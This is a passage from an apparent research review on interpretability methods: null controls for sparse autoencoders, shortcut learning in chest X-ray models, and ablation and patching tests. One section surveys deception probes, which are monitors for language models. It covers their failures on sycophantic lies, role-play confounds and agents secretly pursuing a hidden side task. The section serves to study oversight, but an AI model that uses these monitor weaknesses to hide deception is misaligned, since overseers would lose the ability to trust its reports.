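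- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent are random and fixed. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The researchers tested all the versions in three ways. For interpretability, they used the detection test on automatically written labels. For sparse probing, they trained a classifier to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single best latent. For causal editing, they changed latent values to alter one fact without affecting others. For example, they might try to make the model output that Paris is in Japan while still outputting that Parisians speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the rest.

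In the paper's main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. Guessing would score 0.5 on the first two tests, so on both, the baselines achieved most of the trained SAEs' gain over guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing result to the number of latents. Among 73,728 latents, some are likely to correlate with any given broad concept. This resembles the search through 950 noise formulas, except that the correlation can be real and hold up on new text, so testing on held-out text wouldn't rule it out.

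No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything, however. These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

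The probing figure of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Across three model layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons can't show that the versions are equally good, because each had only three runs.

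### What the frozen versions still learn

The main objection to these results is that the baselines are only partly random. As Shi and colleagues point out, training still adjusts the biases, the thresholds and either the encoder or the decoder, whichever isn't frozen. A good score could come from those trained parts.

Which part of the SAE is frozen matters for interpretability, because a label describes when a latent activates, which depends on the encoder. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn to activate on recognisable kinds of text, so its readable latents aren't surprising. An SAE with a frozen encoder is a better null control, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

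The soft-frozen decoder can also change more than its name suggests, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37°. A latent that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore turn towards it until their similarity is 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given feature, but partial alignment may be enough to edit a fact.

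Their results are consistent with this. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 reduced the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, and the fully frozen decoder scored only 0.55. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 for altering the target and 1 for preserving the rest, or 0.5 overall. Freezing the decoder therefore removed about three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over making no change.

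Trained SAEs also outperform frozen ones on other tests. When the classifier could use five latents instead of one, trained SAEs beat the best baseline by between 3.0% and 7.9%. Shi and colleagues also cite work by Makelov and colleagues on sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Anna". The task was to control the model's choice of name by editing only a few latents, and an SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones.

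An SAE that scores 0.90 on interpretability may have found directions that the model uses, but the score can't establish this when a frozen SAE with nearly random directions scores almost as well. The frozen baselines also don't show that SAEs find nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

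### Choosing a null control

Beating a null control is a minimum requirement, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) argues. The choice of control determines what the comparison can rule out.

| Null control | What it destroys | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled across all examples | Any link between activations and the concept | The activations and the share of each label |
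| One random label per word | The link between labels and grammar | Word identity, which a probe can memorise |
| Labels shuffled within groups | The link between labels and individual cases | Differences between groups, such as early and late positions |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | The special status of single neurons | All the information in the layer, and the distances between activations |
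| Random weights, trained word embeddings | What the layers learned | What the embeddings learned, and patterns in the text |
| Random weights throughout | Everything the network learned | The architecture and patterns in the text |
| SAE with a frozen decoder | The learned directions | Learned rules for when latents activate |
| SAE with a frozen encoder | Most of what determines when latents activate | Learned thresholds and directions |
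| Fresh noise in place of each word | The consistent identity of words | The trained weights |

The choice can then proceed in five steps:

1. State the claim and the most likely way to get the same score if the claim is false. For "this layer computes sentiment", the rival explanation might be that words such as "awful" already reveal the answer.
2. Choose a control that destroys what the claim is about and preserves the rival explanation. Random layers on top of trained embeddings do this for sentiment. Fresh noise would be too easy to beat, because it also destroys the words. A random rotation would be useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can read rotated activations equally well, but it suits the claim that single neurons are easier to read than mixtures of them.
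3. Repeat the whole procedure on the control, including any search for the best latent and any writing of labels. Comparing the best of 73,728 trained latents with one random direction would be unfair to the random direction.
4. Use at least 20 random draws when they are cheap, as rotations and shuffled labels are, and report the size of the gap as well as the p-value. Training an SAE took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one processor, so studies of frozen SAEs will usually have fewer draws and should show how much the results vary.
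5. Check that the test can detect a difference at all. On the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, every version scored close to 0.5 for causal editing, including the trained SAE, so a tie there says little about whether training helped. Adding a method known to work makes this easier to see. In the chess experiment, probes trained on labelled positions scored 0.98, which showed that the information was present and that the SAEs had missed some of it.

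## Telling a concept from something that merely accompanies it

A feature can far outperform any null control and still have the wrong name, because a spurious correlate is a real pattern in the data. Suppose a feature in an X-ray model activates on patients with pneumonia. It works on patients held out of training, reappears in every training run and easily beats random features. But if most of the patients with pneumonia had their X-rays taken in bed with a portable scanner, the feature could be responding to the scanner. It would still pass these tests, because the scanner accompanies the disease in the held-out patients too. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a spurious correlate in this way.

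### X-ray models that detected the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested the networks on new patients from the same hospitals and on patients from a third system, in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

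| Training data | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Most of the combined model's apparent advantage over the other two came from telling the hospitals apart. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, about the same as the models trained at a single hospital. Ranking patients by how common pneumonia was at their hospital, without using the X-rays, would have scored 0.861.

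To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues made training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its scores are uncertain by about ±0.09, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be due to chance.

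An X-ray contains many clues to the hospital it came from. Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but covering them wouldn't have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

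In a more extreme case, many early COVID-19 detection models learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a model of this kind, using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and negative images from the NIH. It did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

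### How 92% accuracy can hide a failure

Suppose a feature is meant to detect pneumonia in 2,000 patients, half of whom have it. In 90% of cases, the patient either has pneumonia and was scanned with a portable scanner or doesn't have it and was scanned with a fixed one. The feature is right in 97% of these cases, but in only 47% of the remaining cases, where the pairing is reversed.

| Group | Patients | Correct | Accuracy |
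|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, portable scanner | 900 | 873 | 97% |
| No pneumonia, fixed scanner | 900 | 873 | 97% |
| Pneumonia, fixed scanner | 100 | 47 | 47% |
| No pneumonia, portable scanner | 100 | 47 | 47% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,840 | 92% |

The feature is 92% accurate overall, but it does slightly worse than a coin toss when scanner and disease conflict. Splitting the results by scanner alone wouldn't reveal this, because the feature correctly classifies 920 of the 1,000 patients on each kind of scanner. The analyst has to split by both scanner and disease. If the hospital later used portable scanners for a random half of its patients, half of the cases would conflict, and accuracy would fall to 72%.

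Conditioning on the companion means checking whether the feature still separates ill patients from healthy ones when the scanner type is the same (the conditional relevance described at the start). Overall, the feature flags 92% of patients with pneumonia and 8% of those without, a gap of 84 percentage points. On portable scanners it flags 97% of patients with pneumonia and 53% of those without, and on fixed scanners 47% and 3%, a gap of 44 points for each type. About half of the feature's apparent ability to detect pneumonia therefore comes from the scanner, although what remains may still be useful. With several companions, or a continuous one such as age, the groups become too small to compare, and the analyst needs a regression model that includes all the companions.

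Both checks require a reliable record of the companion and enough conflicting cases. With 200 patients instead of 2,000, only 20 would conflict, and the 47% would be uncertain by about 22 points either way. In the first COVID-19 dataset, no cases conflicted, so nobody could have separated the disease from its source there.

Labeling errors can mislead, as chest drains in X-rays show. Doctors use drains to treat a collapsed lung, so they often appear in X-rays of patients with that condition. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. They found a smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, for probes on MedCLIP, a newer model trained on medical images and text. This may mean that MedCLIP relies less on drains. But the drain labels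 for patients without a collapsed lung came from another network, and three images the researchers picked out showed a drain despite being labeled "no drain".

A low score on conflicting cases also doesn't prove that the companion is responsible. For example, patients with pneumonia who are well enough to walk to a fixed scanner may have milder disease, which is harder to see.

### Testing at a new site

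Data from a new site can expose a shortcut that nobody has identified, as the Spanish X-rays did. But performance can drop for other reasons. The positive images from scientific publications probably showed obvious signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled positive may have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Performance still dropped, and it also dropped when they used simpler models.

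If performance doesn't drop at a new hospital, the companion may be present at both sites. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still detect a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body at new hospitals. A model could use either to predict COVID-19 wherever it correlated with the disease. They concluded that only a minority of their model's performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, since some of the performance that remained at the new hospitals could also be due to shortcuts.

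The new site therefore has to differ in how the accompanying feature relates to the diagnosis. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol for prostate biopsies, warns that results will be too optimistic if scanner and diagnosis are linked in the same way in the training and validation data. The distance between sites is not enough to tell whether this link differs. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a model on positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain, expecting fewer shortcuts, but it too did much worse on outside data.

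### Changing one thing at a time

A matched pair is two cases that differ in only one respect. If they differ only in something that accompanies the concept, and the feature or the prediction changes between them, the model must be responding to that accompanying thing.

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The marker from the positive X-ray multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by about a million (13.85 on the log scale), and the marker from the negative X-ray divided the odds for the positive patient by about 280. Pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a model, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the positive patient's odds by as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative patient's odds by as much. This is strong evidence that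 the markers affected the model's output for that pair of images, but estimating the average effect would require many pairs.

The reverse test adds the disease and leaves everything else unchanged. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add one finding, such as a lung mass, to normal X-rays. All four diagnostic models tested changed their predictions for other findings. In the model least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Training a new model on both edited and real images improved its AUC at outside hospitals for five of the six findings, by 1% to 11%.

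Edits like these often change more than intended. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic, but the generator also enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of images when adding most other findings, and in 92% when adding fluid in the lungs. A higher prediction of an enlarged heart after such an edit may therefore be correct. Someone has to check the edited images for unintended changes, and even experts may miss subtle ones.

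### Companions that nobody suspects

An accompanying factor is hardest to rule out when nobody has thought of it, because comparing results by group, conditioning and using matched pairs all require identifying the factor first. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. A network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test X-rays. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network trained to detect it could have used the department as a shortcut even within one hospital. Zech and colleagues discovered the inverted colours only when they looked through the images by hand.

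Expert review is useful for this reason, especially if the expert knows how the data was collected as well as what the disease looks like. A radiologist knows that the corner of an image contains no sign of pneumonia, while a technician may know why a marker is there. But some cues are invisible to both. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes classifiers for Alzheimer's disease that used traces of sex and race in brain scans, even where people couldn't see them.

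Several methods search for companions without starting from a particular one:

- Predict the source. The analyst trains a classifier to identify the hospital, scanner or year from the same images or activations. If it succeeds, and the disease rate differs between sources, a shortcut is available, though the model may not use it. This requires records of where each case came from.
- Map the influence. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. In the COVID-19 models, these included markers, image edges and the diaphragm. Such a map shows where the influence comes from but not what it is, so a difference in sharpness across the whole image is easy to miss.
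- Redraw the cases. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generator to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign, but also added and removed markers and altered the image borders.
- Test for common faults. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect only one property, such as sharpness or contrast. They could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A clean result covers only the properties on the list.

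These methods identify properties that may accompany the concept, and the analyst can then test them with groups or matched pairs. If the methods find none, an unknown accompanying property is less likely but still possible.

### Features learned without labels

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that a network can learn shortcuts to a diagnosis even if nobody tells it the diagnosis. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner.) They used PubMedCLIP, a network that had learned by matching medical images with their captions. Without changing the network, they trained a simple classifier on its activations to detect COVID-19. As in DeGrave and colleagues' study, the positive X-rays came from a public collection on GitHub and most of the negative ones from the NIH, but this time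 some negative images also came from GitHub.

The classifier's overall balanced accuracy was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative ones. The 40% figure is based on only 25 images, so the true rate could be from about 20% to 60%. Even 20% would be a serious problem in a clinic, where patients are more like the varied GitHub group.

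These errors could have come from the classifier, which did learn from labels, so the researchers also examined PubMedCLIP itself. They used a method that traces the similarity between two images back to pairs of regions. In their examples, PubMedCLIP treated pairs of positive X-rays as similar because both contained written annotations. The method required no information about where the images came from or what the classifier was for.

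They found similar faults in general image networks. When they put a logo on every picture of a truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP, which learns from images and captions, fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The accuracy of a network trained on labels fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%. After they removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy with the logos returned to 85.0%. They also found a fault in a simple factory-inspection detector that looked for products that differed from photographs of good ones. The share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26% when a better method was used to shrink the photographs, because the detector had relied on fine-grained noise that the new method removed.

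Kauffmann and colleagues blame the learning methods more than the data. Detecting text helps CLIP match pictures to captions, so text is a good feature for its original task. Text becomes a spurious correlate only when someone uses CLIP's activations to diagnose COVID-19.

Models of tissue slides have a similar problem on a larger scale. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the activations of foundation models, large networks that other researchers reuse for many tasks, were organised more by medical centre than by biology, partly because laboratories stain tissue differently. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer type for another, it was often because the images came from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the centre could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy from nine of the ten models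 it tested.

Further training can reduce the medical centre's influence on a model's features. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that an index of how far biology outweighs the medical centre rose for every model tested, in most cases towards 0.9, with little loss in the ability to distinguish tissue classes. The improvement covers differences in staining and scanning, so the features may still reflect other things that accompany the biology.

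### Probes for truth and deception

A probe that detects lies would help people monitor language models, but the lies in its training data come with many other features. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list dramatic vocabulary, villainous characters, role-play and negative sentiment among them. To test whether probes respond to these, they wrote honest texts that kept some surface features of deceptive ones, including sarcasm and recitals. Two probes published by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025 often classified these texts as deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had acknowledged that their probes might detect the topic of deception instead of deception itself.

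Negated statements can reveal that a probe detects something that merely accompanies truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements without negation. From the fourth layer on, they distinguished true from false almost perfectly. On negated statements, however, probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. They may detect whether words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false one "Paris is not in France". Probes in the middle layers handled both kinds of statement, but the test without negation gave no reason to prefer those layers.

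Probes can also fail on a new kind of lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every type did well on all of them, so the model contains a direction they share. This doesn't show how well that probe would do on a type of lie it wasn't trained on.

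More varied training data often helps. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that deception probes scored above 0.96 on standard tests but did badly when the texts changed. After training on several writing styles, they averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they hadn't seen. But the kind of variety matters. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) explained 70.6% of the variation in probes' performance, while the choice of training data explained only 2.5%. The paper takes this as a sign that probes detect the intent to deceive. But the training pairs contrasted honest with dishonest instructions, so the probes may partly detect the instruction to lie, which would be absent if a model lied on its own initiative.

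Length is an easier confound to remove. The lie prompts in *Rift* (2026) averaged 72.9 tokens and the honest ones 42.8, so a probe could have told them apart by length alone. The probe still transferred between languages after the honest prompts were padded with neutral filler to equal length.

The strongest recent results come from a much larger training set. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. Half were honest and half dishonest, with controls for length and number of messages. The probes were then tested on AI agents that used computer tools while secretly working on a second task. The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two test environments, although most of the training data were much simpler conversations.

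In part of their method, the researchers add a question after each of the agent's actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They score the activations once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", then use the difference between the scores, which cancels out most of the influence of the topic and setting.

In another test, two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, which was true for one and a lie for the other. A probe distinguished them with an AUC of 0.995, so it can't have relied on the wording. However, the models had been trained differently, and the probe might have detected that one was familiar with the goal rather than that it was lying. A further control could have the models discuss the same goal without lying about it.

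### When the companion is a legitimate sign

Something that merely accompanies a concept can still be evidence for it. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to travel to the radiology department, and these patients may well be more likely to have pneumonia. Whether a feature should use the type of scanner depends on the decision it will inform. The scanner may be a good sign for estimating how many beds a hospital will need, but when a doctor is diagnosing one patient from an X-ray, it can lead them to count the same evidence twice. At Mount Sinai, the odds of pneumonia were about 1.43 times as high on the wards as in the emergency department. A doctor who already allows for this and then treats the model's score as independent evidence could apply that factor twice, multiplying the odds by about 2.04.

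A feature that merely accompanies a concept can also predict it at every site and still be useless for the purpose. Zech and colleagues point out that a model meant to detect collapsed lungs might learn to detect chest drains, which accompany the condition in many hospitals. In an emergency department, it could then miss the patients who need it most, because they don't have a drain yet. This is close to target leakage, since the drain usually follows the diagnosis.

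The question is harder in cancer testing. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues studied models that predict gene mutations and other markers from pictures of tissue. The data covered 8,221 patients with four types of cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI models cheating in biomarker predictions* (2026). The models' performance often depended on related markers, the tumour's grade or its total number of mutations. These are all real biology, but if a drug works only against tumours with a particular mutation, a high-grade tumour without it won't respond. The researchers conclude that the models can't replace molecular tests but may help decide which patients to test first, as Oncology News' *Are AI pathology tools seeing real biology — or hidden bias?* reports.

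The people who build a model can measure how much it relies on a companion, but they shouldn't decide alone whether that is acceptable. In medicine, the clinicians who will act on the result and answer for it should decide, and patients should have a say when the companion is something like sex or race. Both groups need to see the results for cases where concept and companion conflict, because those are the patients the shortcut harms. Similarly, if a deception probe only selects transcripts for people to read, false alarms about role-play waste some of their time, but a company that used the probe's score as proof that a model had lied would first need to rule out role-play.

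## Testing whether the model uses the feature

A probe may detect lies in every kind of text tested, yet the model's later layers may not use the direction the probe reads, because the probe learns its own weights. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that encodes the tense of a sentence and one that encodes its length. If the next layer multiplies the first activation by 3 and the second by 0, a probe can read the length perfectly, but that neuron has no effect on the output. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

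### Removing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on the last layer of BERT. For each of six grammatical properties, they took these steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer.
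4. Pass the remaining activations to the part of BERT that outputs words, and measure its accuracy.

Removing many directions does damage whatever they contain, so the researchers also removed the same number of random ones.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy at the start | Word accuracy before | Word accuracy after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
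| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

A probe could tell whether a word starts a phrase much more accurately than guessing, which was right 59% of the time, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing information about finer parts of speech made BERT get most words wrong. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT, although six properties are too few to measure a correlation well.

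This shows only that BERT does not use information about phrase starts after its last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. The result also depends on the task. In this test, BERT could see the words it had to output. When the researchers hid those words, removing the information about phrase starts lowered its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

### Ablation, steering and patching

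Elazar and colleagues' method is a form of ablation, one of three common interventions. An input with activations (2, 1) has a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 on the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

- Ablation removes the feature's contribution. Subtracting 2v leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. Researchers often set the score to its average instead, because zero may itself be unusual.
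- Steering adds a chosen amount of the direction. Adding 3v gives (3.8, 3.4), which scores 5.
- Patching copies the score from another input. The researcher runs the model on the second input, records its score, then runs the first input again with that score in place of its own. If the second input scores 5, the result is again (3.8, 3.4), but this time the model itself has supplied the amount.

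Researchers can also patch a whole layer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of storing a layer's activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserting them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris", the layer probably carries information about the landmark's location.

| Intervention | If the output changes as predicted | If it doesn't |
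|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The output depended on the feature for these inputs | The model can do without the feature, another part has replaced it, or the test is too weak |
| Steering | The feature can influence the output at this strength | The feature has no such influence, or the strength, layer or prompt was wrong |
| Patching | The difference between the two inputs can affect the output through this feature | The information takes another route, or copies elsewhere outweigh the patch |

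A successful steering experiment is weak evidence that the model uses the feature when nobody intervenes. SAEs whose feature directions were kept close to random could edit facts about as well as trained SAEs. Ablation comes closer to testing normal use, but it can only reveal an effect on inputs where the feature is active.

### Enriched features that fail an ablation test

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measures how often a plausible name survives an intervention. It distinguishes a descriptive test, which checks what the feature goes with, from a consequence test, which checks something else that should be true if the name is right. It then defines three rates:

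- The null acceptance rate is the share of deliberately empty candidates that pass the descriptive test.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of genuine candidates that pass it.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, excluding the nulls, that also pass the consequence test.

A physics example in the same paper shows why the first two belong together. A common test of a simplified description of a physical system is whether its variables predict their own future values. A description that sets every state to zero passes, since zero always follows zero. In one set of simulations, this test accepted 47 of 72 empty descriptions, a null acceptance rate of 0.65. Also requiring the description to preserve measurable quantities reduced that rate to 0, while all 24 genuine descriptions still passed, a positive acceptance rate of 1. A test that rejected everything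 would also have a null acceptance rate of 0, but its positive acceptance rate would be 0 as well.

The main experiment on neural networks used SAEs trained on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The descriptive test measured each latent's enrichment, the largest factor by which any next token became more frequent when the latent was active. If that token is "river", which comes next 0.1% of the time overall but 2% when the latent is active, the enrichment is 20. The researchers accepted latents with an enrichment above 4.

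For each layer, they tried four nulls: a random direction, a scrambled copy of a real latent's direction, a noisy copy of it, and a latent that almost never activated. All 16 failed the enrichment test, so the null acceptance rate was 0. But these nulls were easy to reject, because none scored above 1.2. Even the noisy copies had lost nearly all the enrichment of the originals, which scored 137 or more.

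The consequence test was ablation on new text. Let ΔL_C be the increase in prediction error where the latent's token comes next, and ΔL_¬C the increase everywhere else. The specificity score is

S_f = (ΔL_C − ΔL_¬C) / SE,

where SE is the standard error of the difference. A latent passes if S_f is above 1.96 and ΔL_C is positive. For example, if ablation raises the error by 0.30 for the token and 0.05 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10, the score is 2.5 and the latent passes. With fewer examples and a standard error of 0.20, the same effect scores 1.25 and the latent fails.

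The researchers took the 150 most enriched latents from each of four layers. Of these 600, they excluded 191 because their tokens were too rare in the new text and 4 because they had no suitable control. They matched each of the remaining 405 with three controls, which were latents from the same SAE that activated about as often and as strongly but were associated with other tokens. Ablation supported 45% of the enriched latents and 0.5% of the controls (2% when using only the first control for each latent). Enrichment is therefore good evidence that a latent has a specific effect, but more than half of the enriched latents failed the ablation test.

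The researchers changed several parts of the method after a first run, including how they defined a concept and ablated a latent. The first run gave 0.46 and 0.07, so the main result doesn't depend on the changes. However, the concepts were single tokens, and the rate could be quite different for broader concepts such as apologies.

### A wrong label or a weak test?

A latent can fail the test because the model doesn't use it for the token in its label, or because the test missed a real effect. To measure how often the test misses effects, the researchers used positive controls. For each token, they calculated the direction that most increases the model's tendency to output that token, then ablated that direction.

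In the two Pythia-160M layers, the test detected 90% of these directions. It supported 40% of the enriched latents there and none of their matched controls. If the test is equally sensitive to the enriched latents, about 0.40 / 0.90 = 44% of them have a specific effect, so weak sensitivity explains few of the failures. But directions chosen for their effect on a token are probably easier to detect than ordinary latents, so the true share could be higher.

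The positive controls failed in Pythia-410M. In one layer, 93% of the control ablations harmed prediction of the chosen token *less* than prediction elsewhere. Where the controls fail, the test's sensitivity is unknown, so a feature's failure is hard to interpret.

In a second test, the researchers activated latents in places where they were normally inactive. This helped the model predict the right token for 65% of the 405 latents, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. In total, 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The activation test had no matched controls, so some of its successes may not be specific to the latent.

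One failed ablation is therefore a poor reason to discard a label. The case against the label is stronger if a positive control of similar strength passes the same test, activating the latent also fails to produce the expected effect, and both results hold for several kinds of prompt.

### Backups that hide an effect

Removing one of the two identical columns in the hospital table changed nothing because the model could use the other. In language models, some of the remaining parts even contribute more after an ablation than they did before.

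McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual sentences and found that later layers can compensate for an ablated one. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer with the effect of ablating it. For most layers and prompts, ablation had the smaller effect, although it should have had the larger one because it also disrupts any later layers that rely on the missing output. In their examples, ablating one layer of attention heads (the parts that move information between words) caused a later attention layer to contribute more.

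Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect on ordinary text in models of various families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original loss. An ablation score can therefore be too low by an amount that varies by prompt.

Removing several parts of a model together can reveal that one backs up another. For example, head A might contribute 2.0 points to the right answer and head B 0.3, but B's contribution might rise to 1.5 when A is missing.

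| Removed | Points left | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | 0 |
| A | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0 | 2.3 |

Heads A and B both look minor when tested separately. But once A is removed, removing B causes a 1.5-point drop instead of 0.3, and this increase identifies B as a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ranks a model's components by this increase. The ranking agreed with separate measurements of self-repair in 11 of 12 held-out cases.

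### Activations that the model never produces

Interventions can also create effects that don't occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain the problem with geometry. Suppose a layer's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Patching single neurons will eventually produce activations outside the normal region for almost any shape of region except a box lined up with the axes.

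Three common methods, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, shifted the activations of real models away from their normal distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it triggers a pathway that the model never normally uses, because that pathway may produce exactly the output change the researcher predicted.

Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network in which this happens. It takes a number x, computes three hidden activations (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third passes x to the output.

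We can now patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The two inputs have different scores on this direction because the first unit differs. Replacing the score for 1 with the score for 5 adds 2 to each of the first two units, which changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had copied the input, although the third unit still holds 1.

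They found a similar case in GPT-2, using sentences like the earlier one in which Tom gives Anna the keys. They trained a direction in one layer's neurons so that patching it would reverse the model's choice of name, and measured how much of the preference for the right name disappeared.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | After removing the part that the next weights ignore |
|---|---|---|
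| The whole neuron layer | −8% | |
| A direction in that layer | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |

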